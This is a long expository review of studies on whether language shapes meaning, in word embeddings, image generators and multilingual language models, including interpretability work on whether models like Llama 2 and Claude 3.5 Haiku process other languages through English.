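The gender of a Spanish noun is very useful for predicting the next word. After *la llave* (the key), the adjective is much more likely to be *pequeña* (small, feminine) than the masculine *pequeño*. Words for women take the same articles and endings, so *llave* shares many neighbours in text with *mujer* (woman) that *puente* (bridge), a masculine noun, does not. A model that represents words by their neighbours will therefore place *llave* a little closer to *mujer*.

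Flint and Ivanova measured this with 36 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German. In embeddings from a program called fastText, the nouns were relatively closer to the word for "man" in the language where they were masculine, and to "woman" where they were feminine. They were also relatively closer to adjectives associated with the matching gender, though only slightly in German. The researchers included both the masculine and feminine forms of each Spanish adjective, so matching endings can't fully explain the Spanish result. BERT showed the effect consistently in Spanish but not in German.

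Spanish speakers have learned the same patterns of agreement, but they have also held keys and walked over bridges, and most of what they know about either doesn't come from grammatical articles. The German and Spanish speakers in Mahajan and Durgin's experiments evidently drew on that kind of knowledge when they judged how strong or large a thing was. A model trained only on text has no such separate source. Training it to predict the next word also favors any pattern that helps, including a purely grammatical one.

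A model can therefore associate oranges with femininity even if none of the people who wrote its training text did. Grammatical agreement, shared ancestry and the meanings of nouns can all contribute to this association.

### Image generators and words for people

Words for people are a different case because their grammatical gender often indicates the person's sex. German has *Chef* for a male boss and *Chefin* for a female one, so a listener who pictures a woman on hearing *Chefin* has understood the word correctly. Psychologists have long studied whether masculine job titles bring fewer women to mind even when they are meant to cover everyone. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, for instance, describes a replication across many laboratories of a German experiment from 2001. Such an effect could exist even if grammatical gender did not lead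 speakers to think of objects such as keys and bridges as male or female.

In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested whether grammatical gender affects how three image generators, DALL-E 3, Ideogram and Flux, depict people. In each of five languages, they chose 40 words whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the French *sentinelle*, a feminine word for a guard. They generated 28,800 images from prompts in those five languages, plus English and Chinese, and used other models to classify the people in the images as male or female.

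Masculine words produced men in 73% of the images, compared with 22% for the English translations. Feminine words had much less effect, producing women in 38% of the images, compared with 28% in English. In DALL-E 3, feminine words sometimes lowered the share of women. German ones produced women in 25% of the images, compared with 53% for their English translations. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have already worked to reduce stereotypes in English, which would hide part of the effect. Compared with Chinese prompts, feminine words raised the share of women by 18 percentage points.

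The difference for masculine words is large, but the prompts differed in more than their nouns. In French, the prompt described *une seule* person *engagée* in work for a feminine noun, and *un seul* person *engagé* for a masculine one. A French reader would take those endings as a hint about the person's sex, and an image generator trained on French captions could do the same. Some of the translations also changed the meaning. The English word "gossip" can mean a person who gossips, stereotypically a woman, but the French *commérage* means the talk itself. A cleaner test would use only nouns that name a person in both languages, with as few words as possible that agree with them in gender.

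## Comparing word meanings across many languages

The experiments on colour, space and gender each covered a small part of the vocabulary. Humboldt and Whorf had made the broader claim that a whole language organises the world in its own way. For a long time scholars could check this only against selected examples, but embeddings now let researchers compare hundreds or thousands of words in dozens of languages at once.

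### The company a word keeps

These comparisons rely on the distributional theory of meaning, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris pointed out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into almost all the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share far fewer. The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

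Neither of them could apply the idea to a whole vocabulary. The psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais did so in 1997. Their program recorded which words occurred in which articles of an encyclopedia, then compressed the record into a list of about 300 numbers for each word. They tested it on synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students. For each question, the program chose the option whose list was closest to that of the given word. It got about 64% right, close to the average score of applicants to American universities from non-English-speaking countries.

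The theory has gaps. "Hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same sentences but mean opposite things, and texts include people's experience of dogs only as far as people write about it. Still, the method is well suited to comparing languages. Researchers can't compare the numbers directly across models, but they can check whether the words closest to "river" in English have translations that are close to *rivière* in French. They don't have to decide beforehand which aspects of meaning matter, and they can compare all 499,500 pairs in a list of a thousand words, far more than any speaker could rate.

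### Two earlier comparisons

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. They measured each word's similarity to its 100 closest neighbours, correlated these similarities with the similarities between the words' translations in a second language, and then repeated the procedure starting from the second language. The average of the two correlations is the word's alignment, which is 1 if the pattern is the same in both languages.

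The English word "beautiful", for example, is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French *beau* is much further from their translations, *multicolore* (0.22), *aimer* (0.32) and *fin* (0.20). Part of this difference probably arises because *fin* also means "end" in French, and this kind of program gives each spelling only one embedding.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned better across languages than words for common animals and objects, which is evidence against the idea that words simply label things everyone perceives alike. The first group had alignments between 0.49 and 0.84, compared with 0.37 for "dog", 0.28 for "water" and 0.12 for both "feather" and "branch". Whether a word referred to something concrete made no significant difference. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to tightly organised sets.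 For example, "ten" has the same relation to "five" wherever people count in tens, and words for close relatives differ mainly by sex and generation.

The researchers' figures for ordinary words look low, but even embeddings from two different collections of English text had an average alignment of only 0.53. An alignment of 0.37 for "dog" is therefore fairly good. The measure also correlates weakly with bilinguals' ratings of how similar translations are, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs, which leaves most of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

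Languages aligned better if their speakers shared more cultural traits, even after the researchers controlled for geography and the languages' history. Random errors in the embeddings wouldn't produce this pattern. Thompson and colleagues take this as support for a "relative" view, in which word meanings are products of culture instead of labels for ready-made concepts. This is a weaker claim than linguistic relativity, because meanings could vary with culture without affecting how people think.

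*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia in 35 languages to compare both close and distant relations between words. The study sorted words into clusters with related meanings, such as foods or body parts. Relations within a cluster were more similar across languages than relations between clusters. For example, two languages might both have "earth" close to "sun" but differ in how close their astronomy words are to their religion words.

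Lewis and colleagues' most original evidence was a set of 38,500 essays written in English by learners with 35 first languages. Because every essay was in English, the researchers didn't need to translate anything. Essays by people with the same first language resembled one another more than they resembled other essays, even among essays with high marks. The researchers conclude that bilinguals write with a "semantic accent" from their first language. They may be right, but learners who share a first language usually also share a country, a school system and perhaps English textbooks, any of which could make their essays alike.

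The two studies disagree about concrete words. In both Wikipedia and the essays, Lewis and colleagues found that concrete meanings varied less between languages than abstract ones, as universalism predicts. They attribute the disagreement to method. They sampled words from the whole vocabulary and compared all of them with each other, while Thompson and colleagues looked only at each word's 100 nearest neighbours. If the result depends on how many neighbours a researcher counts, it is too early to say that either finding describes the languages themselves.

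### A comparison of 81 languages

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) covered more languages than either earlier study. It started from a standard list of 207 basic meanings, such as "hand", "rain", "two" and "die". Removing unusable data left 196 meanings in 81 languages, or 3,240 language pairs.

The researchers used two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R-large. An encoder is a language model that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides, and a multilingual encoder handles many languages with a single network. They gave each encoder individual words without surrounding sentences and recorded the numbers its last layer produced.

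Within each language, they calculated how dissimilar every pair of concepts was, which gives 19,110 values for 196 concepts. They then compared the order of these values between two languages, using the formula

$$d = 1-\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, a correlation between ranks. The result is 0 if the two languages put all the pairs in the same order, about 1 if the orders are unrelated, and 2 if one order is the reverse of the other.

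An invented example with four concepts, and so six pairs, shows how this works. The table gives the dissimilarity of each pair in three imaginary languages, with its rank in brackets.

| Pair | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother–father | 0.2 (1) | 0.4 (2) | 0.6 (4) |
| river–rain | 0.3 (2) | 0.5 (3) | 0.7 (5) |
| mother–river | 0.6 (3) | 0.3 (1) | 0.3 (1) |
| father–river | 0.7 (4) | 0.9 (6) | 0.5 (3) |
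| mother–rain | 0.8 (5) | 0.7 (4) | 0.4 (2) |
| father–rain | 0.9 (6) | 0.8 (5) | 0.8 (6) |

For $n$ pairs without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two languages. For A and B, the squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. So $\rho$ is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66, and the dissimilarity is 0.34. For A and C, the squares add up to 32, so $\rho$ is only 0.09 and the dissimilarity is 0.91.

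The real languages were about as far apart as A and C. The average dissimilarity was 0.910 with mBERT and 0.932 with XLM-R-large, which correspond to correlations of about 0.09 and 0.07. The order of the pairs in one language would account for less than 1% of the variation in their ranks in another.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the correspondence could be due to chance. They shuffled the concept labels within each language 2,000 times, moving them only within the same group of meanings, so that the numbers for "rain" might be labelled "snake". The real languages were more alike than the shuffled ones every time, for both encoders and in every group of meanings. This shows that some correspondence exists, but not that it is strong, because an average over 3,240 pairs of languages is so stable that even a tiny correspondence will put it above every shuffled average.

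### Which meanings differed, and between which languages

The researchers divided the concepts into four groups. The table shows the average dissimilarity in each.

| Group | Concepts | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociocultural | 59 | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Grammar and function words | 21 | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Body, people and kinship | 67 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature and motion | 49 | 0.924 | 0.977 |

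Both encoders gave the lowest dissimilarity for sociocultural meanings and the highest for nature and motion. This main finding seems surprising because customs vary more from place to place than the sun and rain do.

The result is less surprising given what the groups contain. The sociocultural group has hardly any words for customs or institutions. It includes five numbers, five colours, many opposites such as "wet" and "dry" or "big" and "small", and actions like "cut" and "wash". "Mother" and "father" are in a different group. Numbers, colours and opposites are the kind of organised sets that Thompson and colleagues found to align well, so the result may have little to do with culture. When Wang and colleagues moved 22 of the original concepts, including the numbers from one to four, to other groups, the difference between the two groups shrank by about a quarter with mBERT and by more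 than a third with XLM-R-large.

With both encoders, sociocultural meanings also differed more between languages that were geographically further apart. The other groups showed no consistent link with distance. With mBERT, meanings for nature and motion were even slightly more alike in distant languages. This doesn't fit well with what Wang and colleagues suggest, that local environments explain why these meanings vary, since neighbouring peoples usually share a landscape and climate.

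Less closely related languages had more dissimilar meanings in all four groups. However, the researchers measured relatedness by how alike the languages' basic words sound, and words that sound alike are often spelled alike. Dutch and Afrikaans both have *wie* for "who", *wat* for "what" and *hoe* for "how". An encoder that receives *wat* on its own produces the same numbers for both languages because the input is the same. The study uses Dutch and Afrikaans as an example of related languages with similar meanings, but for these words the measured similarity follows from the spelling. Shared spelling could also account for much of the general link between relatedness and similarity of meaning.

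### How much of the difference comes from the encoders?

Presenting words without context can also make languages look more different than they are. English "die" is spelled like a German word for "the", and mBERT was trained on a lot of German. In a sentence, the other words would make the intended meaning clear. Both encoders were trained on running text, so an isolated word is an unusual input for them.

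The measured dissimilarity between languages also depends on the layer used. When Wang and colleagues checked mBERT, the dissimilarity of sociocultural meanings rose from 0.828 in the middle layers to 0.874 at the last layer, which they used for their main results. Function words also had their highest dissimilarity at the last layer. The languages were the same throughout, so the increase comes from how the network processes words.

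If the two encoders were measuring a property of the languages, their results should largely match on which languages are alike. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of results across the 3,240 language pairs.

| Concepts | Agreement between encoders |
|---|---|
| All | 0.57 |
| Sociocultural | 0.53 |
| Body, people and kinship | 0.36 |
| Nature and motion | 0.21 |
| Grammar and function words | 0.17 |

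For nature and motion, the two encoders' agreement is only 0.21, so one encoder's results barely predict the other's. The high dissimilarity in this group may therefore be due mainly to the encoders representing these words badly.

Uneven training data is another likely cause. The 81 languages include Piedmontese, Chechen and Chuvash, which have far less text online than English. The researchers excluded Javanese because mBERT produced identical numbers for more than half of its words.

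In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) showed that having little text can make a language look very different from English. They trained a separate set of embeddings for each language and scored how well a program could match English words with their translations. With all of Wikipedia, the score was 0.572 for Spanish and 0.066 for Quechua, an Indigenous language of South America. When the researchers cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua text, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. Even two sets of English embeddings didn't match perfectly until the smaller text reached about a million sentences for common words and five million for rare ones.

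Basque was still harder than Spanish to match with English after the researchers equalised the amount and topics of the text and removed word endings, although the gap shrank from 0.291 to 0.129. The experiment shows that a shortage of text can look like a difference between languages, but because it used older embeddings, it doesn't show how much of the 0.91 is due to a lack of text.

*Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared about a thousand meanings in 53 languages, using embeddings from much larger collections of text. When the researchers described each concept by its similarity to all the others, much as Wang and colleagues did, the average correlation between languages was about 0.4. The two studies used different concepts and languages, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. But a correlation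 four times as high suggests that much of the divergence in the 81-language study comes from the encoders and how that study used them. Newer language models, which process words in context and may share more of their internal representations across languages, could give a different figure again.

### What speakers themselves say

Wang and colleagues collected no judgements from people, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether their results match what speakers think. They predict that speakers of different languages will agree more about how the sociocultural concepts are related than about how the concepts of nature and motion are related.

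Nobody seems to have tested this yet, but Fu and colleagues asked 253 speakers of eight languages about a standard list of 207 concepts. Each person rated how strongly each concept was associated with 13 dimensions, including colour, taste, sound, number and emotion. A pattern shared by all participants accounted for about 66% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between languages accounted for only about 4%.

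This agreement is much stronger than the encoder results suggest, though the question was also easier to agree on. People everywhere will say that blood has more to do with colour than thinking does. But two people could rate every concept identically for colour and taste and still disagree about whether a river is more like a road or a mother.

A better test would ask speakers directly how similar pairs of concepts are. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) already provides such ratings, covering 1,888 pairs of words in 12 languages according to *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025). It includes languages with relatively little text online, such as Welsh and Kiswahili, so researchers could check whether those languages still look unusual when people do the rating. They would need enough pairs from each of the groups that Wang and colleagues compared, and would have to keep the languages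 separate, whereas the 2025 study averaged across them.

### From usage to thought

Suppose a perfect model, trained on unlimited text, found that Russian writers use "river" and "mother" in more similar ways than English writers do. One explanation is that phrases such as "Mother Volga" lead Russian speakers to think of rivers as motherly. Another is that they already think of rivers this way and their phrases express it. Or people who depended on a great river for food and transport may have come to both think and speak of it as a mother, and would have done so in any language. All three explanations predict the same text, so a better model or more data wouldn't show which is correct.

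This is the objection Lenneberg made to Whorf, that evidence about how people talk is not independent evidence about how they think. Comparing 81 languages instead of two doesn't answer it. In Barbara Malt's study, for example, speakers of different languages named containers differently but agreed about which ones were similar. A comparison of embeddings could have found the difference in naming but missed the agreement about similarity.

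The links with culture and climate make the third explanation more plausible. In the embeddings that Fu and colleagues studied, climate was the strongest predictor of differences in meaning, ahead of the languages' history. It was also the strongest in the ratings, although eight languages give only 28 pairs to compare. Assigning a single location to a language like English or Spanish is also crude, because its speakers live in many climates. Even if surroundings explain how two languages came to differ, children who grow up elsewhere could still acquire the same habits of thought by learning the language.

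Accidents of language are more useful for separating these explanations. Lewis and colleagues note that a word sometimes has two unrelated meanings for purely historical reasons, as English "bank" does. Rivers and finance share no feature that explains the common name. They propose teaching some people invented words that link unrelated things, and teaching others a new fact that links the same things. If only the invented word made the things seem more alike, language would be the cause. A non-linguistic test, such as how often people confuse pictures of the two things in memory, would make the result more convincing.

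## What multilingual models do internally with different languages

When a multilingual model answers a French question in French, the answer doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have processed the question in French throughout. It may in effect have translated the question into English, worked out an answer and translated that into French. Or it may have a shared concept space, with internal representations that are much the same whatever language the question is in.

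At least one writer has concluded that language models refute Whorf. That conclusion fits a concept space shared across languages, in which the language of a question makes little difference to the middle of the computation. If the space is mostly English, the models look more like an extreme case of linguistic relativity, because one language affects how the network handles all the others.

### Reading, swapping and steering internal states

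The simplest way to look inside a model is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To choose its next token, a model takes the list of numbers from its last layer and compares it with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. The lists in earlier layers have the same length, so researchers can make the same comparison early, as if the network ended there. The probability of a token $t$ is

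$$P(t)=\frac{e^{u_t\cdot h}}{\sum_{s} e^{u_s\cdot h}},$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $u_t$ is the stored list for the token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The product $u_t\cdot h$ is large when the two lists point in the same direction.

With the logit lens, researchers can only observe a model's internal states. To find out what a state does, they can copy it from one prompt into another, a method called activation patching. Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian word for "snow" and another asks for the Chinese word for "salt". If a state copied from the first prompt makes the model answer the second with the Chinese word for "snow", the state contained the concept but not the output language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes such an experiment from 2025, in which researchers could change the concept and the language independently. The network determined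 the language in earlier layers than the concept.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding numbers to its states. They might subtract the state for "bad" from the state for "good" and add the result, multiplied by a chosen strength $\gamma$, while the model continues a different text:

$$h' = h+\gamma\,(h_{\text{good}}-h_{\text{bad}}).$$

If numbers computed from these English words make a Spanish text more positive, the model must represent "good" and "bad" in partly the same way in both languages.

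### Llama 2 and the detour through English

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that still came to 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* (flower) without a translation. The researchers used Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly.

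The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. In the first 40, the lens produced almost random tokens. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The pattern was much the same when the model had to fill in a missing word, and weaker when it only had to repeat a word.

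Most of what Llama 2's middle layers contained had no direct effect on the choice of the next token, so the logit lens couldn't detect it. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model's internal common language "is not English but concepts", and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English.

### Why English words don't prove an English state

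The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it returns the nearest word even when a state belongs to no language. An invented example with three numbers in each list shows how a neutral state can look English. The first number represents the meaning "flower", the second the language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third everything else.

| | Meaning | Language | Everything else | Product with the state |
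|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 2 | 0 | 9 | |
| English token "flower" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinese token *huā* | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 88%. The state's language number is zero, so the state is no more English than Chinese, and the third number, by far the largest in the state, doesn't affect the result. "Flower" gets the higher probability because its stored list has a larger number for meaning. Wendler and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in Llama 2.

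The vocabulary also favours English. Llama 2 has single tokens for many English words but splits many words in other languages into pieces. Only 13% of the Russian words in the study were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 55% of the French. The detour through English seemed smaller for languages with tokens of their own.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They examined the same internal states in up to 12 models in three ways. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each state to resemble the states in the last layer. The third recorded where the states for each language usually lie and matched each new state to the language it most resembled, without using the vocabulary.

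The logit lens often suggested English where the other two methods favoured the language of the question. In Llama 3.1, for example, English was still prominent under the lens in layers where the location method already favoured the question's language.

None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it could hide a real English stage. The location method might respond to a language's script instead of the language itself. But if three reasonable measurements of the same state give different languages, the logit lens alone is not enough to conclude that a model works in English.

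The results also depend on the model. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between two languages other than English, English words remained strong competitors in Llama 2. They were weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. So even if the detour through English was real in Llama 2, it isn't a fixed feature of language models.

### Nouns, verbs and the word "the"

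Wendler and colleagues studied single words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it showed no English equivalents for *du* and *le*.

The researchers then counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, the figure was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which supports the most languages of the four. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, English equivalents rarely appeared for prepositions and articles.

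This may be partly because many function words have no good English equivalent. French *du* can mean "of the" or "some", depending on the sentence, so the lens can't always detect a matching English word. The result still matters for linguistic relativity, because Whorf thought grammar influenced thought more than individual words did. A model could have the same concept of water in every language and still handle grammar separately in each.

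Schut and colleagues also steered the models to write about particular topics. Steering vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing in. The source language shouldn't matter much if the concept space is neutral between languages, so they concluded that the models make important decisions in a space close to English.

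This is better evidence than the lens provides, because it concerns what changes the output. But the models were trained on far more English than any other language, so they may represent English words more accurately. The steering numbers derived from English would then be less noisy, even if the space were not biased toward any language.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that models represent facts separately from languages. The researchers took the same question about a capital city in two languages and blended the models' internal states for the two versions. The models were generally about as accurate as with the original questions, and the blend mainly affected which language they answered in. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) compared 28 pairs of languages in three models and likewise found that the models represent language identity in largely separate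 directions, with more overlap between similar languages.

### A shared space without English

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model brings different kinds of input together in one space. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which a central hub combines what people know from sight, hearing and other sources.

They first compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. In the middle layers of all four models they tested, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence. They then applied the logit lens. Llama's intermediate states looked English when the input was Chinese, while those of Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, looked Chinese when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear intermediate language, and the lens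 mostly produced symbols with no obvious meaning, although BLOOM also represented translations similarly.

The comparison strongly suggests that a shared space doesn't have to be English. The dominant training language affects which words lie nearest to the shared space, but BLOOM had a shared space without any dominant language.

Wu and colleagues also showed that the shared space affects what a model writes. Steering the model with numbers derived from the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the mood of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as using numbers from the equivalent words in those languages. Unlike Schut and colleagues, they found no general advantage for English.

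Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

They used an additional network, called a transcoder, to break the models' activity into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the text. For each feature, they calculated

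$$H=-\sum_{\ell}p_\ell\log p_\ell,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language $\ell$. The score is zero if the feature responds to only one language and highest if it responds equally to all of them.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This pattern appeared whatever the share of English in the training data, even in the model trained without English. Much smaller models with four layers did not show it, so a network may need a certain depth to develop it. As in the study by Schut and colleagues, the models handled determiners such as "the" largely separately in each language.

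Results from an audio model give a further reason not to assume that a model works in the language of the words nearest to its internal states. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers played English recordings to the model and asked about them in English. Of the real words they decoded from its intermediate states, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. One piece of music produced the word for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. It seems unlikely that the model was translating English into Chinese in order to answer in English.

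### Tracing the opposite of "small"

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It found that features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Together these activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and helped select "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

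The researchers then replaced one part at a time.

| Features they replaced | Features they put in | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
| The language of the question | Another language | The same answer in the new language |

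These experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can use the same steps in different languages. But only 20 of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual were active for all three questions, and only 10 substantially influenced the answer in all three. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers also had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength.

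However, the features for largeness were connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so the researchers described English as the default output. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites a related finding that models have significantly fewer neurons specific to English than to other languages, which would make sense if a default language needs fewer neurons of its own.

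The experiment used one easy question about a concept that all three languages express with a simple word. To test whether the result generalized, the researchers compared features across translated paragraphs. The features overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic's plain-language summary takes this overlap as evidence that there is no separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running side by side.

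Context also increases the overlap. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so the increase probably reflects the paragraphs' meaning. This is further evidence that comparing isolated words, as in the study of 81 languages, exaggerates the differences.

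Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared successive generations of models. They switched off individual neurons in 20 openly available models to see which ones mattered for each of six languages. In most cases, fewer than 1% did. Newer generations of a model generally had a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six languages to neurons that didn't, and were harmed more when the shared neurons were switched off. Within a model series, this ratio correlated closely with performance on multilingual tests, at 0.92 on average.

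The trend fits Anthropic's finding about larger models, but "abstract thought" is a generous description of it. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text without these neurons, and a neuron could be essential for that in every language without being involved in reasoning. Their formula also counts a neuron that matters for five of the six languages as exclusive to one.

### Cause and effect in Chinese and English

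While the studies so far mostly looked for what languages share, *Under the Shadow of Babel* looked for differences in how models handle causal reasoning in Chinese and English. The researchers wrote 400 short chains of events in both languages. In one, a toaster heats, the bread toasts and an aroma spreads. The model had to say what finally happens if the toaster heats. Another version described the events in reverse, from the aroma back to the toaster.

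The researchers measured attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes later ones. In the model they studied most closely, Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion weights, subjects and words such as "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and words such as "then" and "therefore" received more in English. When the chain began with the cause, the cause received the most attention in Chinese, while attention was more even in English.

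They argue that Chinese writers usually put causes first and that the model learned this habit too rigidly. This small model's accuracy supports this explanation, but the accuracy of the larger Qwen models does not.

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
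| Qwen1.5 14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |

The smallest Qwen model scored more than 14 percentage points lower in Chinese when the effect came first, while the four larger Qwen models did slightly better in that order. Mistral 7B's score also dropped, but by less. The drop looks more like a weakness of less capable models than a lasting effect of Chinese.

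The researchers say that the model copes with effect-first English because English writers often use that order. This explanation also has a problem, because the English test sentences were hardly normal English. One reads "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats". Familiarity with ordinary sentences of the form "X happened because Y" may not explain the model's success on sentences like this.

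The attention patterns are more consistent, and the researchers also report differences in the larger models. But a reader has to look for the cause in different places when sentences are built differently, and this doesn't require a different idea of causation. When the small model answered correctly in both languages, its internal states for matching English and Chinese chains were very similar. This suggests that the language affects how the model extracts the information more than what it represents afterwards.

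### Do these models refute Whorf?

The developer David Noel Ng thinks shared representations are evidence against Whorf. In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), he gave four recent models 64 sentences, covering eight topics in each of eight languages. He reasoned that if language shapes a model's thinking, the model should represent two Hindi sentences on different topics more similarly than a Hindi sentence and its Japanese translation.

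Ng found that in the middle layers, sentences about photosynthesis grouped together whatever their language, and so did sentences about soup. The early and late layers grouped sentences by language. The pattern appeared in all four models, which came from different companies and included Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Ng concludes that the models "strip language away to think" and that linguistic determinism "doesn't survive", though he accepts that language may still influence thought.

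The averages he gives for Qwen3.5 are less dramatic. Translations had a similarity of 0.902, compared with 0.891 for sentences in the same language on different topics and 0.829 for sentences that shared neither language nor topic. So sharing a topic raised similarity by 0.073, only slightly more than the 0.062 from sharing a language. If these averages include the early and late layers, the middle layers may show a clearer difference.

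The topics were also very far apart, while the dispute over linguistic relativity is about much finer differences, such as whether two shades of blue seem further apart to someone whose language has a separate word for each. Sentences chosen because they translate easily can't test this. Ng acknowledges that photosynthesis is an easy case and that the effects of features such as grammatical gender remain an open question.

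He also considers whether the shared space is really English, and replies that Qwen and GLM, both trained heavily on Chinese, show the same pattern as the other models. This is a good reply to the claim that every shared space is English, and it agrees with what Wu and colleagues found. But it leaves open whether each model's dominant language shapes its shared space. In Baichuan-2, translations were also similar to each other, but the space they shared was closer to Chinese.

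Another objection is that the training text contains many translations, so a model may learn to match languages because this helps it predict the translations. Ng answers with a second experiment, in which English descriptions, Python code and mathematical formulas for the same idea also became more similar in the middle layers. However, textbooks often print a formula next to its explanation, and programmers write comments beside their code, so these forms also appear with translations of a kind.

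The opposite reading, that English shapes everything else, has better support for some models than for others. English has a privileged position in Claude 3.5 Haiku and an even stronger one in Llama 2. If a model's English associations affect its answers in Hausa, that would resemble the influence Whorf described, except that it would come from a language other than the one in use. To establish this, researchers would need to show that a specifically English association changed a Hausa answer, not just that English words lie close to the model's concepts. Comparing answers across languages, including the values they express, is a separate test.

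### More like a bilingual than a monolingual speaker

Whorf compared people who had grown up with different languages, whereas a multilingual model is one network that learned many languages together. Each adjustment that improves its French can also change how it processes Chinese, and using the same features for both languages requires fewer features overall. One might therefore expect joint training to produce a shared space, even if each language alone would have led to different concepts.

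The closest human comparison to a multilingual model is a person who speaks several languages. Such people can carry habits from one language into another, as speakers of Indigenous languages did when they followed Spanish conventions for describing space. Even if someone who speaks both Russian and English thinks about blue the same way in both, people who speak only Russian may still think about it differently from people who speak only English.

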